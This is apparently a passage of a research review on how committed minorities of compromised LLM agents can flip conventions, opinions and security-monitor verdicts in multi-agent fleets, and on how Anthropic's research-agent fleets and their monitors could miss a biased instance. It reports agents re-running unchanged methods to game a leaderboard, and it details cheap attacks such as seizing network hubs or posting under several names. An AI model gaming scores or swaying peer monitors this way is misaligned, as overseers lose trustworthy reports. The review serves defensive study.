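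Critics objected that the models might be repeating what they had learned about such games in training, and that it was trivial for a model to keep picking a word that had worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the objection overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The origin of the behaviour matters less for security, since a committed minority can still shift the consensus even if the models learned the behaviour in training. It matters more for whether the percentages would carry over to a very different task.

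### Ten thousand agents on four networks

In these experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rarely true of a deployed system. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) were the first to measure the critical fraction on networks, in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Their attack tests involved 10,000 agents, too many to query a live model at every step, so they used policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted earlier from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. None of these is a current frontier model. A policy lists how likely the model is to choose each of two words for every possible memory of up to five rounds, 1,365 memories in all. The policies had closely matched direct simulations with the models.

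The words came from a benchmark of social stereotypes and formed eleven pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "young" and "old". Passaro and colleagues used four networks:

- A fully connected network, which is the same as random mixing.
- A regular network, in which every agent has exactly four links.
- A heterogeneous network, in which agents average 8.6 links, about half have only four or five, and a few hubs have up to 100.
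- A nearly even network, in which agents average 4.8 links and 84 per cent have four or five.

Every ordinary agent began with a memory full of successful rounds using the established word. Passaro and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each number of committed agents to find, within one percentage point, the smallest committed fraction that flipped the population in at least half of the runs. They tested every pair of words in both directions. On the two uneven networks, they put the committed agents at the best-connected positions, at the worst-connected ones, or at random.

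On the heterogeneous network, the median critical fraction was 3 per cent with the committed minority at the hubs, 16 per cent with it at random positions and 35 per cent with it at the positions with the fewest links. Apart from ties, the order was the same for every model, word pair and direction.

### Why hubs are cheapest

At each step, the simulation picks a random link and the agents at its two ends talk. An agent with 100 links therefore takes part in 25 times as many conversations as an agent with four. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents on the heterogeneous network have 55 links on average, so they hold about 16 per cent of all link ends. If committed agents occupied those positions, an ordinary agent would meet one in about 16 per cent of its conversations.

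That is also the critical fraction for random placement. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for every placement, using the formulas that generated the networks. (The calculation isn't in the paper.)

| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical fraction | Their share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Heterogeneous | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
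| Heterogeneous | Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |
| Nearly even | Best connected | 6.4% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Fewest links | 15.4% | 13% |

Placement changes how many committed agents an attacker needs, but in each network the median population tips when those agents hold roughly the same share of link ends, regardless of placement. These are medians over four models and eleven pairs of words, so the match may not hold for each combination. It arises because an ordinary agent responds to the words it receives, and it receives the committed word equally often whether that word comes from 260 hubs or 3,490 agents with few links.

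Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found a similar effect in a model where some agents communicate more than others. Bringing about a new consensus took about a tenth as many committed agents when they were highly active as when they were chosen at random.

The advantage of hubs depends on how often agents use their links. If each agent instead started the same number of conversations with random neighbours, a hub on the heterogeneous network would take part in about five times as many conversations as an agent with few links, rather than nearly 13 times as many. A laboratory could therefore reduce the risk from compromised hubs by limiting how many instances read any one instance's messages. It should also check message logs as well as the map of which instances are linked.

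A hub also has to be stubborn to have this power. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents try to agree on red or blue. An agent earned 20 pence if the group agreed on its own colour, 15 pence if it agreed on the other, and nothing otherwise. In one condition, the five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. Across six open-source models, only 26 of the 180 games in this condition ended in agreement, all on blue. In comparable experiments with people, well-connected minorities tended to win. The five hubs made up 14 per cent of the group, well above the median for hubs in Passaro and colleagues' tests, but they had a reason to give in because agreeing on blue paid them 15 pence and failing to agree paid nothing.

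### What a test with random mixing misses

A laboratory that tested its fleet by letting instances meet at random would miss the effect of hubs, because all positions would be the same. It might also get the wrong critical fraction for randomly placed agents. The table gives the median critical fractions that Passaro and colleagues found with random placement.

| Model | Convention under attack | Regular, four links | Nearly even | Heterogeneous | Fully connected |
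|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

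For GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ's weak conventions, the networks with fewer links were easier to tip. Results from random mixing would suggest that a population of Phi-4 agents can hold its convention even if a quarter of its members are committed to another, but half as many could flip it on the regular network.

Local clusters probably explain this. If 13 per cent of agents are committed and any agent can talk to any other, each ordinary agent hears the new word from committed agents in about 13 per cent of its conversations. If each agent instead has four fixed neighbours, about 8 per cent of ordinary agents will by chance have at least two committed neighbours. These agents hear the new word in at least half of their conversations, so they are likely to switch and then influence their other neighbours. Xie and colleagues also found a slightly lower threshold on sparse random networks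 in the original game.

Llama's strong conventions went the other way and were hardest to overturn on the regular network. Its weak conventions were so fragile that the network made no significant difference. In six of the nine pairs tested in that direction, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the weak convention, and in two other pairs it collapsed with none. QwQ's strong conventions showed no clear trend, and three of its pairs had one word that was almost impossible to replace. On the fully connected network, replacing one of the words for age required over 99 per cent of the population to be committed, while replacing the other required 0.3 per cent.

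The 3 per cent figure for hubs on the heterogeneous network also needs care because it is a median. A few very resistant pairs raised the mean critical fraction to 9 per cent, but an attacker who can choose which pairs to target will look for the fragile ones.

Network structure can also change the outcome when nobody is committed. GPT-4o populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when fully connected, but 95 per cent of them settled on "he" on the regular network. Sparse networks were also up to 12 times slower to settle, which would give a laboratory more time to notice an attack. Jones and colleagues found that structure still matters for a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol. Without messages, its agents agreed in 28 of 30 games on a network with hubs but in none of 30 on a network of tight cliques.

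### The case that topology does not matter

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), from the same month, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, but it studies beliefs rather than names. Dhayalkar tested eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on 45 claims, some true, some false but widely believed, and some uncertain. Each test gave a model a prior credence in a claim and another participant's estimate, then asked for an updated credence. Across 73,080 tests, the models often broke the rules that classical theories of consensus assume. When the prior credence and the other participant's estimate differed by at least 0.30, between 5 and 24 per cent of updates, depending on the model, moved away from that estimate.

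Most models also drifted in one direction whatever they heard, and small drifts add up. A group whose average credence rises by 0.02 each round goes from 0.3 to near certainty in 35 rounds. Dhayalkar ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, then used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 for 30 rounds. Populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims. Two of the four were very small Qwen models that agreed with true and false claims about equally. The other two, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, drifted less, but 83 and 88 per cent of their simulated populations still came to believe the false claims.

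Across 27 networks, the number of links and how well they held the network together explained none of the variation in the final average credence. In the groups of 12, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The wording of messages also affected the result, with populations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ending at an average credence of 0.30 when agents stated their estimates confidently and 0.61 when they hedged.

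Dhayalkar also held up to 10 per cent of the agents at a credence of 0.95. These fixed agents moved the population's average by at most 0.15 and mostly prevented agreement instead of persuading the others. In Llama populations, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero.

Some of this fall may come from Dhayalkar's definition of consensus, which was a standard deviation of credences below 0.12. If the committed agents are included, a population with 10 per cent at 0.95 and everyone else at 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.135, so it wouldn't count as a consensus. The small movement in the average is more informative. The committed agents would raise it by 0.085 even if everyone else stayed at 0.1, so they can't have persuaded many others.

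The two studies mostly measure different things. Passaro and colleagues asked how many committed agents it takes to move a population from one stable agreement to another, while Dhayalkar asked where a population's average belief ends up when the model is already biased for or against the claim. Dhayalkar never varied where the committed agents sat, so the study provides no evidence about hubs. It also tested no committed share above 10 per cent, which is below most of the critical fractions that Passaro and colleagues found for strong conventions with random placement, so the committed agents might well have failed to flip a convention even if they had been trying to.

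Where the studies overlap, they agree that the choice of model matters more than the network. In Passaro and colleagues' fully connected populations, the median critical fraction ranged from 0.2 to 43.5 per cent, depending on the model and the direction of attack. Excluding Llama's weak conventions, the network changed this fraction by a factor of about three at most.

The choice of network can determine whether a population agrees at all, even if it has little effect on the average belief, so Dhayalkar goes too far in advising designers that it hardly matters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game with live calls to Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks of 16 agents. Every agent had three links, so the networks differed only in how those links were arranged. The more clustered networks consistently kept more competing words in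 use. When agents remembered ten rounds, these networks settled about three times as fast as the others, but often on several local conventions instead of one.

### Agreement without evidence

An agent in a naming game is right to switch to its neighbours' word, because its only task is to match them and no experiment could show that the old word was better. The critical fractions therefore measure how easily agents give up an agreement that nothing outside the group supports.

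For this reason, a laboratory shouldn't treat the 3 per cent at hubs as the share of compromised instances that could overturn a research finding. Dhayalkar's populations are a little closer to research because their claims are true or false, but the agents exchange only estimates and can't test anything either. Their errors came from the models themselves and required no committed agents.

Conventions can still affect findings when they determine how a fleet measures its results. In the training example, the quick keyword check for refusals makes the new method look worse than the standard one, but reading the transcripts shows that the new method is better. If the instances choose the check mainly because the others use it, a committed minority could switch the whole fleet to it. Every honest instance would then report accurate counts that favour the standard method, and more runs would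 only strengthen the wrong conclusion. The instances could discover the mistake by comparing the two measures on the same transcripts, but they have little reason to do so if they treat the scoring method as a settled convention.

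## Copies of one language model under peer pressure: two experiments of 2026

Language models copy each other's opinions as well as words, and two experiments of 2026 measured this in groups of copies of a single model. In one, committed agents could flip the whole group, which stayed flipped after they left. In the other, committed agents made up half of the group and raised the rate at which the rest dismissed a security alert from about 53 to 69 per cent, but the rate fell back once they were gone.

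### Opinions without arguments

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents, each holding one of two opposed opinions. Most of the 100 pairs of opinions were political, such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration", and a few were harmless, such as cats and dogs. At each step:

1. The simulation picks one agent at random.
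2. The agent reads a list of every other agent's current opinion, under random names and in random order.
3. It replies with the opinion it wants to support and nothing else.

The agents have no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt includes neither their previous opinions nor any evidence or reward for agreeing. The nine models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, and those that can reason before answering did so minimally or not at all. Every agent sees all the others, so an attacker gains nothing from choosing its place in the network, unlike in those that Passaro and colleagues tested.

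The share of agents starting on each side could determine a group's final position. Copies of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always agreed on self-identification. When 90 per cent started on biological classification, virtually every run ended there, and when 70 per cent did, some runs ended on each side. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group ended up supporting renewable energy however few agents had started there.

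De Marzo and colleagues call the reversed outcome collective misalignment, which is a strong term for what they measured. A group settled on the opposite of the opinion it would have reached from an even split, and in many of the opinion pairs, neither opinion is objectively correct.

### The response curve

Let m be the share of agents who support opinion A minus the share who support B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent picks A follows this curve closely for almost every model and pair:

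P(m) = (1 + tanh(β(m + h))) / 2

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, or how sharply an agent's choice follows the majority. The number h is the model's built-in preference, positive if the model favours A and negative if it favours B.

Suppose β is 2, h is 0 and 70 of 100 agents support A. Then m is 0.4, and an agent that reads the list picks A 83 per cent of the time. Because 83 is more than 70, the majority grows until it reaches about 98 per cent. If β were 0.8, agents would pick A only 65 per cent of the time, and the majority would shrink until the group was evenly split. The outcome changes at β = 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

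A strong preference can override conformity. The group can stay trapped on the opinion that its members don't prefer only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

This limit is 0.14 when β is 1.5 and 0.27 when β is 2. An agent with β = 2 and a preference of 0.27 would pick its preferred opinion about 74 per cent of the time if the others were evenly split, so even a fairly clear preference doesn't rule out a trap.

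More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell inside this trapping region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary with 20 random pairs for each model, starting each group with 95 per cent of its agents on the opinion they didn't prefer. Groups mostly kept that opinion if their pair was inside the region and mostly returned to the preferred one if it was outside.

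The curve stayed S-shaped under five wordings of the prompt, but β and h changed enough for some pairs to cross the boundary. A laboratory therefore can't measure the curve once and assume it holds for every prompt its agents receive. The effect of group size is also unsettled. In the 2026 tests, conformity held steady or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while built-in preferences weakened. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which tested older models, found that conformity weakened in large groups.

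Agents that know their own previous answer also respond to peer disagreement along an S-shaped curve. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told models their previous answers and how many of their ten peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini changed its answer when a minority disagreed.

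### How many committed agents it takes

De Marzo and colleagues then added committed agents to the list that everyone reads. Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let s be 1 if the committed agents support A and −1 if they support B. The balance of opinion that agents see, with the committed agents included, now settles where

m = tanh(β(m + h)) + z(s − m)

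If z is small, the group stays close to its original opinion. At the tipping point that balance disappears, and the group has nowhere to settle except on the attackers' side. This happens at

z_c = β(1 − tanh²(β(m + h))) − 1

where m is the last balance before the group tips. Both equations have to hold at once, so finding z_c takes a short numerical search.

When a group with β = 1.5 and no built-in preference has settled on B, about 93 per cent of its members support B at any time. Committed agents who support A make A look more popular than it is, so a few more ordinary agents choose it, which makes it look more popular still. With nine committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones, this process stops at a new balance where B still has a large majority. With ten, the process continues, and the group tips to A once about 24 per cent of the ordinary agents have moved there.

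The table shows how many committed agents it takes for every 100 ordinary ones. (These figures aren't in the paper; they come from solving its two equations.)

| Conformity (β) | Agents lean towards the attackers' opinion (by 0.1) | No preference | Agents lean against it (by 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 11 | 19 | 28 |
| 3 | 23 | 32 | 43 |

Stronger conformity makes a settled group harder to tip, because the ordinary agents conform to each other more than to the attackers. It also widens the trapping region, the range of opinions on which the group will stay flipped. De Marzo and colleagues warn that larger models tend to conform more strongly, which puts more opinions inside this region. By their formula, an attacker would also need more agents to flip the group.

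They report that adversarial agents can be enough in some cases even when they make up less than 10 per cent of the group. Their example attack, on the gender pair, used 35 committed agents against 50 ordinary ones, or 41 per cent of the total. These figures are compatible because thresholds vary from pair to pair and 35 was probably more than the attack needed. In a separate test of the same pair on Gemma 3 27B, the group flipped with no more than 30 committed agents. But the 10 per cent figure describes a case that favours the attacker. When agents have no preference, the formula gives a threshold that low only if β is about 1.5 or less.

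The paper places the smallest thresholds deep inside the trapping region, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Deeper in the region, conformity is stronger or the preference is weaker, and stronger conformity raises the threshold. Small minorities succeed near the edges of the region, where conformity is barely strong enough to hold a majority together or where the attackers push agents towards something they already prefer.

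The formula counts opinions as they appear in the list, so an attacker can also gain influence by appearing more often. De Marzo and colleagues note that a small minority can tip a group if it produces more content than everyone else. Ten committed agents that each post under two names would have the effect of 20.

### Why the shift can outlast the attackers

After the 35 committed agents left, the 50 ordinary ones kept the new opinion. None of them remembered the attack. Each one read a list in which nearly every agent supported the new opinion, then chose that opinion too, which kept the list as it was. Removing the attackers takes their entries off the list but leaves those of the agents they converted.

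In the matching case outside the trapping region, 225 committed agents, 82 per cent of the group, argued against renewable energy alongside 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents still went back to supporting renewable energy after the committed ones left.

Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. De Marzo and colleagues measured it by changing the number of committed agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The group flipped at different points in each direction, and the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones. The sweeps may overstate the effect a little, because the group had only 50 update steps at each level. If a step means one agent's reply, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent answered about once before the number changed. A group that was merely slow to respond would then also flip at different points in each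 direction. The runs that started with 95 per cent on one side don't have this problem, and they support the same boundary.

### Twelve monitors and a security alert

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B act as security monitors judging the same alert, such as a large data transfer shortly after someone changed the access permissions. Each can escalate the alert for investigation or dismiss it as harmless. In every round the simulation draws 12 random pairs. The two members of a pair choose without seeing each other's choice, and then each records what happened in a memory that holds its last five meetings. According to the prompt, an agent earns 100 points for matching its partner and loses 50 for differing.

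Every agent is honest for the first 15 rounds. The simulation then replaces some of them with committed agents that always dismiss the alert, usually with a fixed, expert-sounding justification.

The main test used a deliberately borderline alert about a data transfer. The data went to an approved backup company, the size and timing matched earlier backups, and a missing log entry arrived late and was in order. Dismissing this alert is not clearly a mistake, so the main results measure how far a group's opinion moves on an open question, not how often the group gets the answer wrong.

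Even before the attack, groups behaved differently from single agents. A single agent dismissed this alert with probability 0.34 and a very similar one, in which the log entry was still missing, with probability 0.39. In groups, the probabilities were about 0.54 and 0.26, so a laboratory that tested only one copy would have wrongly predicted that groups would dismiss the second alert more often.

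### Forecasting an attack in advance

Magistrali and Shani used only records from the honest rounds to predict the effect of an attack. They first measured g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its last five partners did. For the alert with the missing log entry, g rises from 0.21 when none of the five dismissed it to 0.66 when all five did. So even when every partner it remembers has dismissed the alert, an agent escalates it about a third of the time.

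Next they calculated how often an agent would see a dismissal. If honest agents dismiss at rate m and k of the 12 agents are committed, that is

φ = (k + (12 − k)m) / 12

They treated an agent's memory as five independent draws at this rate, which gives the probability of each value of d. Averaging g(d) over those probabilities gives the rate at which honest agents would respond. The forecast is the value of m at which this response rate equals m, so the group's behaviour reproduces itself.

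With four committed agents, for example, the honest agents are forecast to dismiss 65.4 per cent of the time. Their partners dismiss 77 per cent of the time, because the committed agents, a third of the group, always dismiss.

| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |
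| 6 | 71.7% | 68.8% |

The rows for two, four and five come from the main test, for which Magistrali and Shani recorded their forecasts before running the attacks. The other two rows come from later runs. Each committed agent adds roughly three percentage points to the honest agents' dismissal rate, with no apparent threshold in the table.

The forecasts were close, but the test was lenient. Magistrali and Shani counted a forecast as successful if it came within five points, and they acknowledge that guessing 65 per cent every time would also have passed, though with an average error five times as large. In groups of 24 and 48, the forecasts again came within five points but were consistently too high. The method did worse on the alert with the missing log entry. After 30 rounds with six committed agents, the forecast was 48 per cent and the observed rate was 60 per cent, so the attack did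 considerably more damage than forecast from the honest rounds.

### Capture and return

An average can hide moments when almost everyone agrees. Magistrali and Shani called a group captured if, at the end of each of three successive rounds, at least 75 per cent of its honest agents had dismissed the alert in their latest choice. With six committed agents, seven of eight groups were captured within 20 rounds and all eight within 60.

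However, one of eight groups with no attackers also met the definition of capture, as did three of eight in another set of runs. Chance explains much of this. If 12 agents each dismiss the alert 54 per cent of the time, nine or more will do so in about 12 per cent of rounds. With only six honest agents left and a rate of 69 per cent, five or more will do so in about 40 per cent of rounds. This calculation assumes that agents choose independently, so it understates how long a streak lasts. Capture in these small groups is therefore weak evidence that the group has moved to a new stable state. None of the ten larger groups without attackers met the definition.

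The groups moved back towards their earlier behaviour when the pressure ended. Once a group was captured, Magistrali and Shani either replaced the six committed agents with new honest ones, made them honest but gave them memories from the captured period, or removed them. They tried each remedy on four groups. All 12 groups left the captured state within nine rounds, and by the end the average dismissal rate was between 52 and 55 per cent. The length of the attack made little difference on the borderline alert, where the rate returned to 53 per cent after either five or 30 rounds of pressure.

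Recovery was less steady than these averages suggest. All four groups that had lost their committed agents without replacement met the definition of capture again about 50 rounds later. They had only six members, so they could more easily agree by chance. In a replication with eight groups, the average never stayed near its starting level for five rounds in a row, and Magistrali and Shani recorded the result as inconclusive.

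### A written rule and written reasons

The agents were much harder to move when the prompt contained an explicit rule. In one test, the rule barred anyone from dismissing an alert if a required audit record was missing, and the record was missing. Honest groups dismissed this alert 1.1 per cent of the time, and the rate was the same with six committed agents who gave no reasons. With six who argued for dismissal, it rose to 4.9 per cent, but no group was captured. This is a strong result because the attackers made up half of the group and the prompt still rewarded matching, but it comes from one rule and one small model.

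Showing agents each other's reasons had mixed effects. In the first test, three committed agents argued for dismissing the alert with the missing log entry. When honest agents' reasons were hidden, the attack raised the dismissal rate from 26 to 47 per cent. Making those reasons visible raised the rate to 43 per cent before the attack began, and it fell to 41 per cent under attack.

A second test, on the borderline alert, separated these effects. Magistrali and Shani copied each group after its honest rounds, then ran one copy with six attackers and the other with none. They compared hidden reasons, genuine reasons, and strings of random words of the same length.

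| What agents saw of honest partners' reasons | Dismissal rate without attack | With attack | Rise | Attacked groups captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 points | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 points | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 points | 1 of 6 |

Reading genuine reasons weakened the attackers' influence on honest agents, but it also made those agents more willing to dismiss the alert to begin with. Groups that read genuine reasons were captured an average of 39 rounds sooner than groups that read random words, the opposite of what Magistrali and Shani had predicted. Sharing reasons would therefore look like a good defence to a laboratory that measured only the attackers' influence, but useless to one that counted only captures.

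### Why one group tips and the other bends

The difference depends on how steeply agents respond to each other. When the share of a group that holds an opinion rises by one percentage point, the agents may respond by raising their support by more than a point. Each further rise is then larger than the last, and the group moves to a new state. If they respond by less than a point, each further rise is smaller than the last and the process stops.

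In the model of De Marzo and colleagues, each one-point shift away from an even split produces a response of β points, so a small shift can keep growing in any group with β above 1. In the borderline alert test, Magistrali and Shani estimated a response of 0.47 points per point near the honest balance. A one-point push therefore grows to about 1.9 points and stops. Only continuing pressure holds the group in its new position, so it drifts back when the attackers leave.

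Magistrali and Shani's agents were the ones with a reward for matching, so one might have expected them to be easier to tip. Several features of the experiment worked the other way. Their agents remembered only five meetings, while De Marzo's read everyone's opinion. A sample of five is often unrepresentative, and this blurs the response. An agent with β = 1.2 that reads the whole list responds to an even split with 1.2 points for every point, but if it saw five random opinions instead, its average response would be just under 1 and the tipping point would disappear. (This calculation is in neither paper.)

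The choice of model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, and De Marzo and colleagues found that it conformed less than most of the larger models and got trapped on fewer opinions. On the gender pair that trapped Gemma, groups of Llama copies always returned to their preferred opinion. The two studies' findings may therefore be consistent for this model and differ only on how typical it is. Magistrali and Shani could not calibrate their method on models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families because these gave almost the same answer every time to nearly every alert, so there was no curve to measure.

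A third difference is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. De Marzo's agents ran at 0.2 and Magistrali and Shani's at 0.7. Magistrali and Shani proved that their fitted curve allows only one stable state by showing that its response can't exceed 0.904. But the uncertainty interval for that limit runs from 0.78 to 1.02, and the limit rose to 1.03 when they recalculated it for a temperature of 0.5. If the limit is above 1, the proof no longer rules out a second stable state, though this doesn't show that one exists. De Marzo and colleagues found little change in their own curves between 0.1 and 0.5, so temperature is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

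A laboratory could run the same check on its own fleet before relying on either result. It would show one instance different mixtures of its peers' verdicts, in the format the fleet uses, and measure how steeply its answers change with the mixture. A slope that stays well below 1 suggests that removing compromised instances would be enough. If the slope exceeds 1, the laboratory should also plan to clear the verdicts that those instances influenced.

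### Questions with right answers, and newer models

Neither experiment let agents test anything. De Marzo's agents had no evidence, and Magistrali and Shani's had only a fixed description of an alert. Like the naming games, the experiments therefore don't measure the influence of new evidence. They also used small or older models with little or no reasoning.

Other studies fill part of this gap, although they test one agent at a time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single correct answer, then showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of trials, or 6.7 per cent when they first reasoned step by step. Telling a model that the peers belonged to its own group raised the rate from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent. Telling it that the peers came from its own model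 family had an effect of similar size, but this was not statistically significant, so the evidence that copies trust each other more than they trust strangers is still weak.

One correct peer from the same group as the majority made no difference to these models. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments with people, by contrast, a single ally cut conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. A lone honest dissenter may therefore help a group of language models less than it would help a human team, at least if it offers only an answer.

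Agents taught to ignore their peers would resist a false majority but also miss real corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often models kept a correct answer under pressure and how often they accepted a correct one after making a mistake. On a set of exam questions, reasoning was the only mitigation that improved both. Magistrali and Shani briefly tested agents that gave equal weight to their private judgement and to what their peers had done. This kept two groups from being captured but reduced the attackers' influence by only 1.6 points, and it had no clear advantage over ignoring peers.

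Current frontier models conform too, but only towards answers that match or resemble those they give alone. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a gap in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen a particular word. If the model sometimes chose that word when alone, a single participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. If the model had never chosen the word alone but its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. Ten participants had no effect when the meaning was far from the favourite. Going from five participants to ten changed little.

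Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that an attacker could therefore lead a model away from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, using only a few agents for each. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found something similar in populations agreeing on names. A smaller committed minority could sometimes reach its target by passing through an intermediate name, although fewer than 10 per cent of such routes required fewer committed agents in total than a direct attack.

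In the training example, the methods differ by five percentage points, so an instance that has seen only a few results could find either conclusion plausible. Its peers' verdicts would probably influence it more there than on a question it could settle with one clear experiment. Nobody has yet measured how a current model weighs a list of its peers' verdicts against data it has just collected.

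## How parallel AI research agents share findings and how some could be compromised

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two fleets of agents that read each other's data and code as well as conclusions. This makes them more like the scientists in the bandit models than like the agents that only traded opinions. The damage a compromised instance could do depends on who reads its results, who summarises them, who allocates the compute and who checks the work.

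### Five researchers and a leaderboard

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a task close to the one in the training example. In each run, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for a training method that would reduce one fault, such as deception or vulnerability to jailbreaks, in a small open model.

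1. Four librarian agents, which run a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Each researcher reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results. It then chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
3. Monitoring agents check the code against the rules and against the paper.
4. The researcher trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
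5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model on questions that the researchers never see. The score goes to the leaderboard and, with the code, to a forum.

All five researchers read the forum, so they form a complete network. Cutting links might make the work worse. In a run on sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user, the fleet closed 23.3 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Without the forum, it closed 17.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

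Every method gets the same compute, which prevents the favouritism that let drug companies spread one group's method. But an agent can still spend all its turns on variations of one idea. The leaderboard aggregates results selectively, because it puts the highest scores at the top. If 150 methods were equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high by luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and guard against it with a benchmark hidden from the agents and an audit in which another model holds simulated conversations with the trained model.

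A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had re-run an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. This resembles the biased production in the tobacco model, since every score is genuine but only the best one counts. One of these re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The best methods reduced all ten faults the fleet worked on and, on seven of them, beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who could not revise their proposals. In a test closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment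 Failures* (2026). This title fits the evidence better because the fleet worked only on faults that an automated test can measure.

### Nine researchers on an open problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the harder problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. Anthropic announced the project in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

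Wen and colleagues' agents share findings on a forum and upload their code to a common store. People launch the agents from a dashboard, but the agents decide what to run. A remote service scores their predictions as often as they ask. Wen and colleagues keep the important logs outside the agents' workspaces so that an agent can't delete them by accident. These logs also provide the independent record that a laboratory would need to catch an agent that reports its results selectively.

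The fleet's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance and the performance the strong model would reach with correct labels. In five days the agents closed 97 per cent of that gap on one dataset. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23 per cent.

### Thirty thousand agents on one platform

Anthropic's everyday use of agents is much larger, with about 30,000 doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a report on a post Anthropic published in September. These agents work on many different tasks rather than on one shared question. The figures also don't show how many other agents a typical agent's findings reach.

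People can directly check only a small part of the work. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People see about 50 of those transcripts, or one in 2,000. Both systems might miss an instance that drew a biased conclusion from ordinary experiments, since each of its actions could be harmless.

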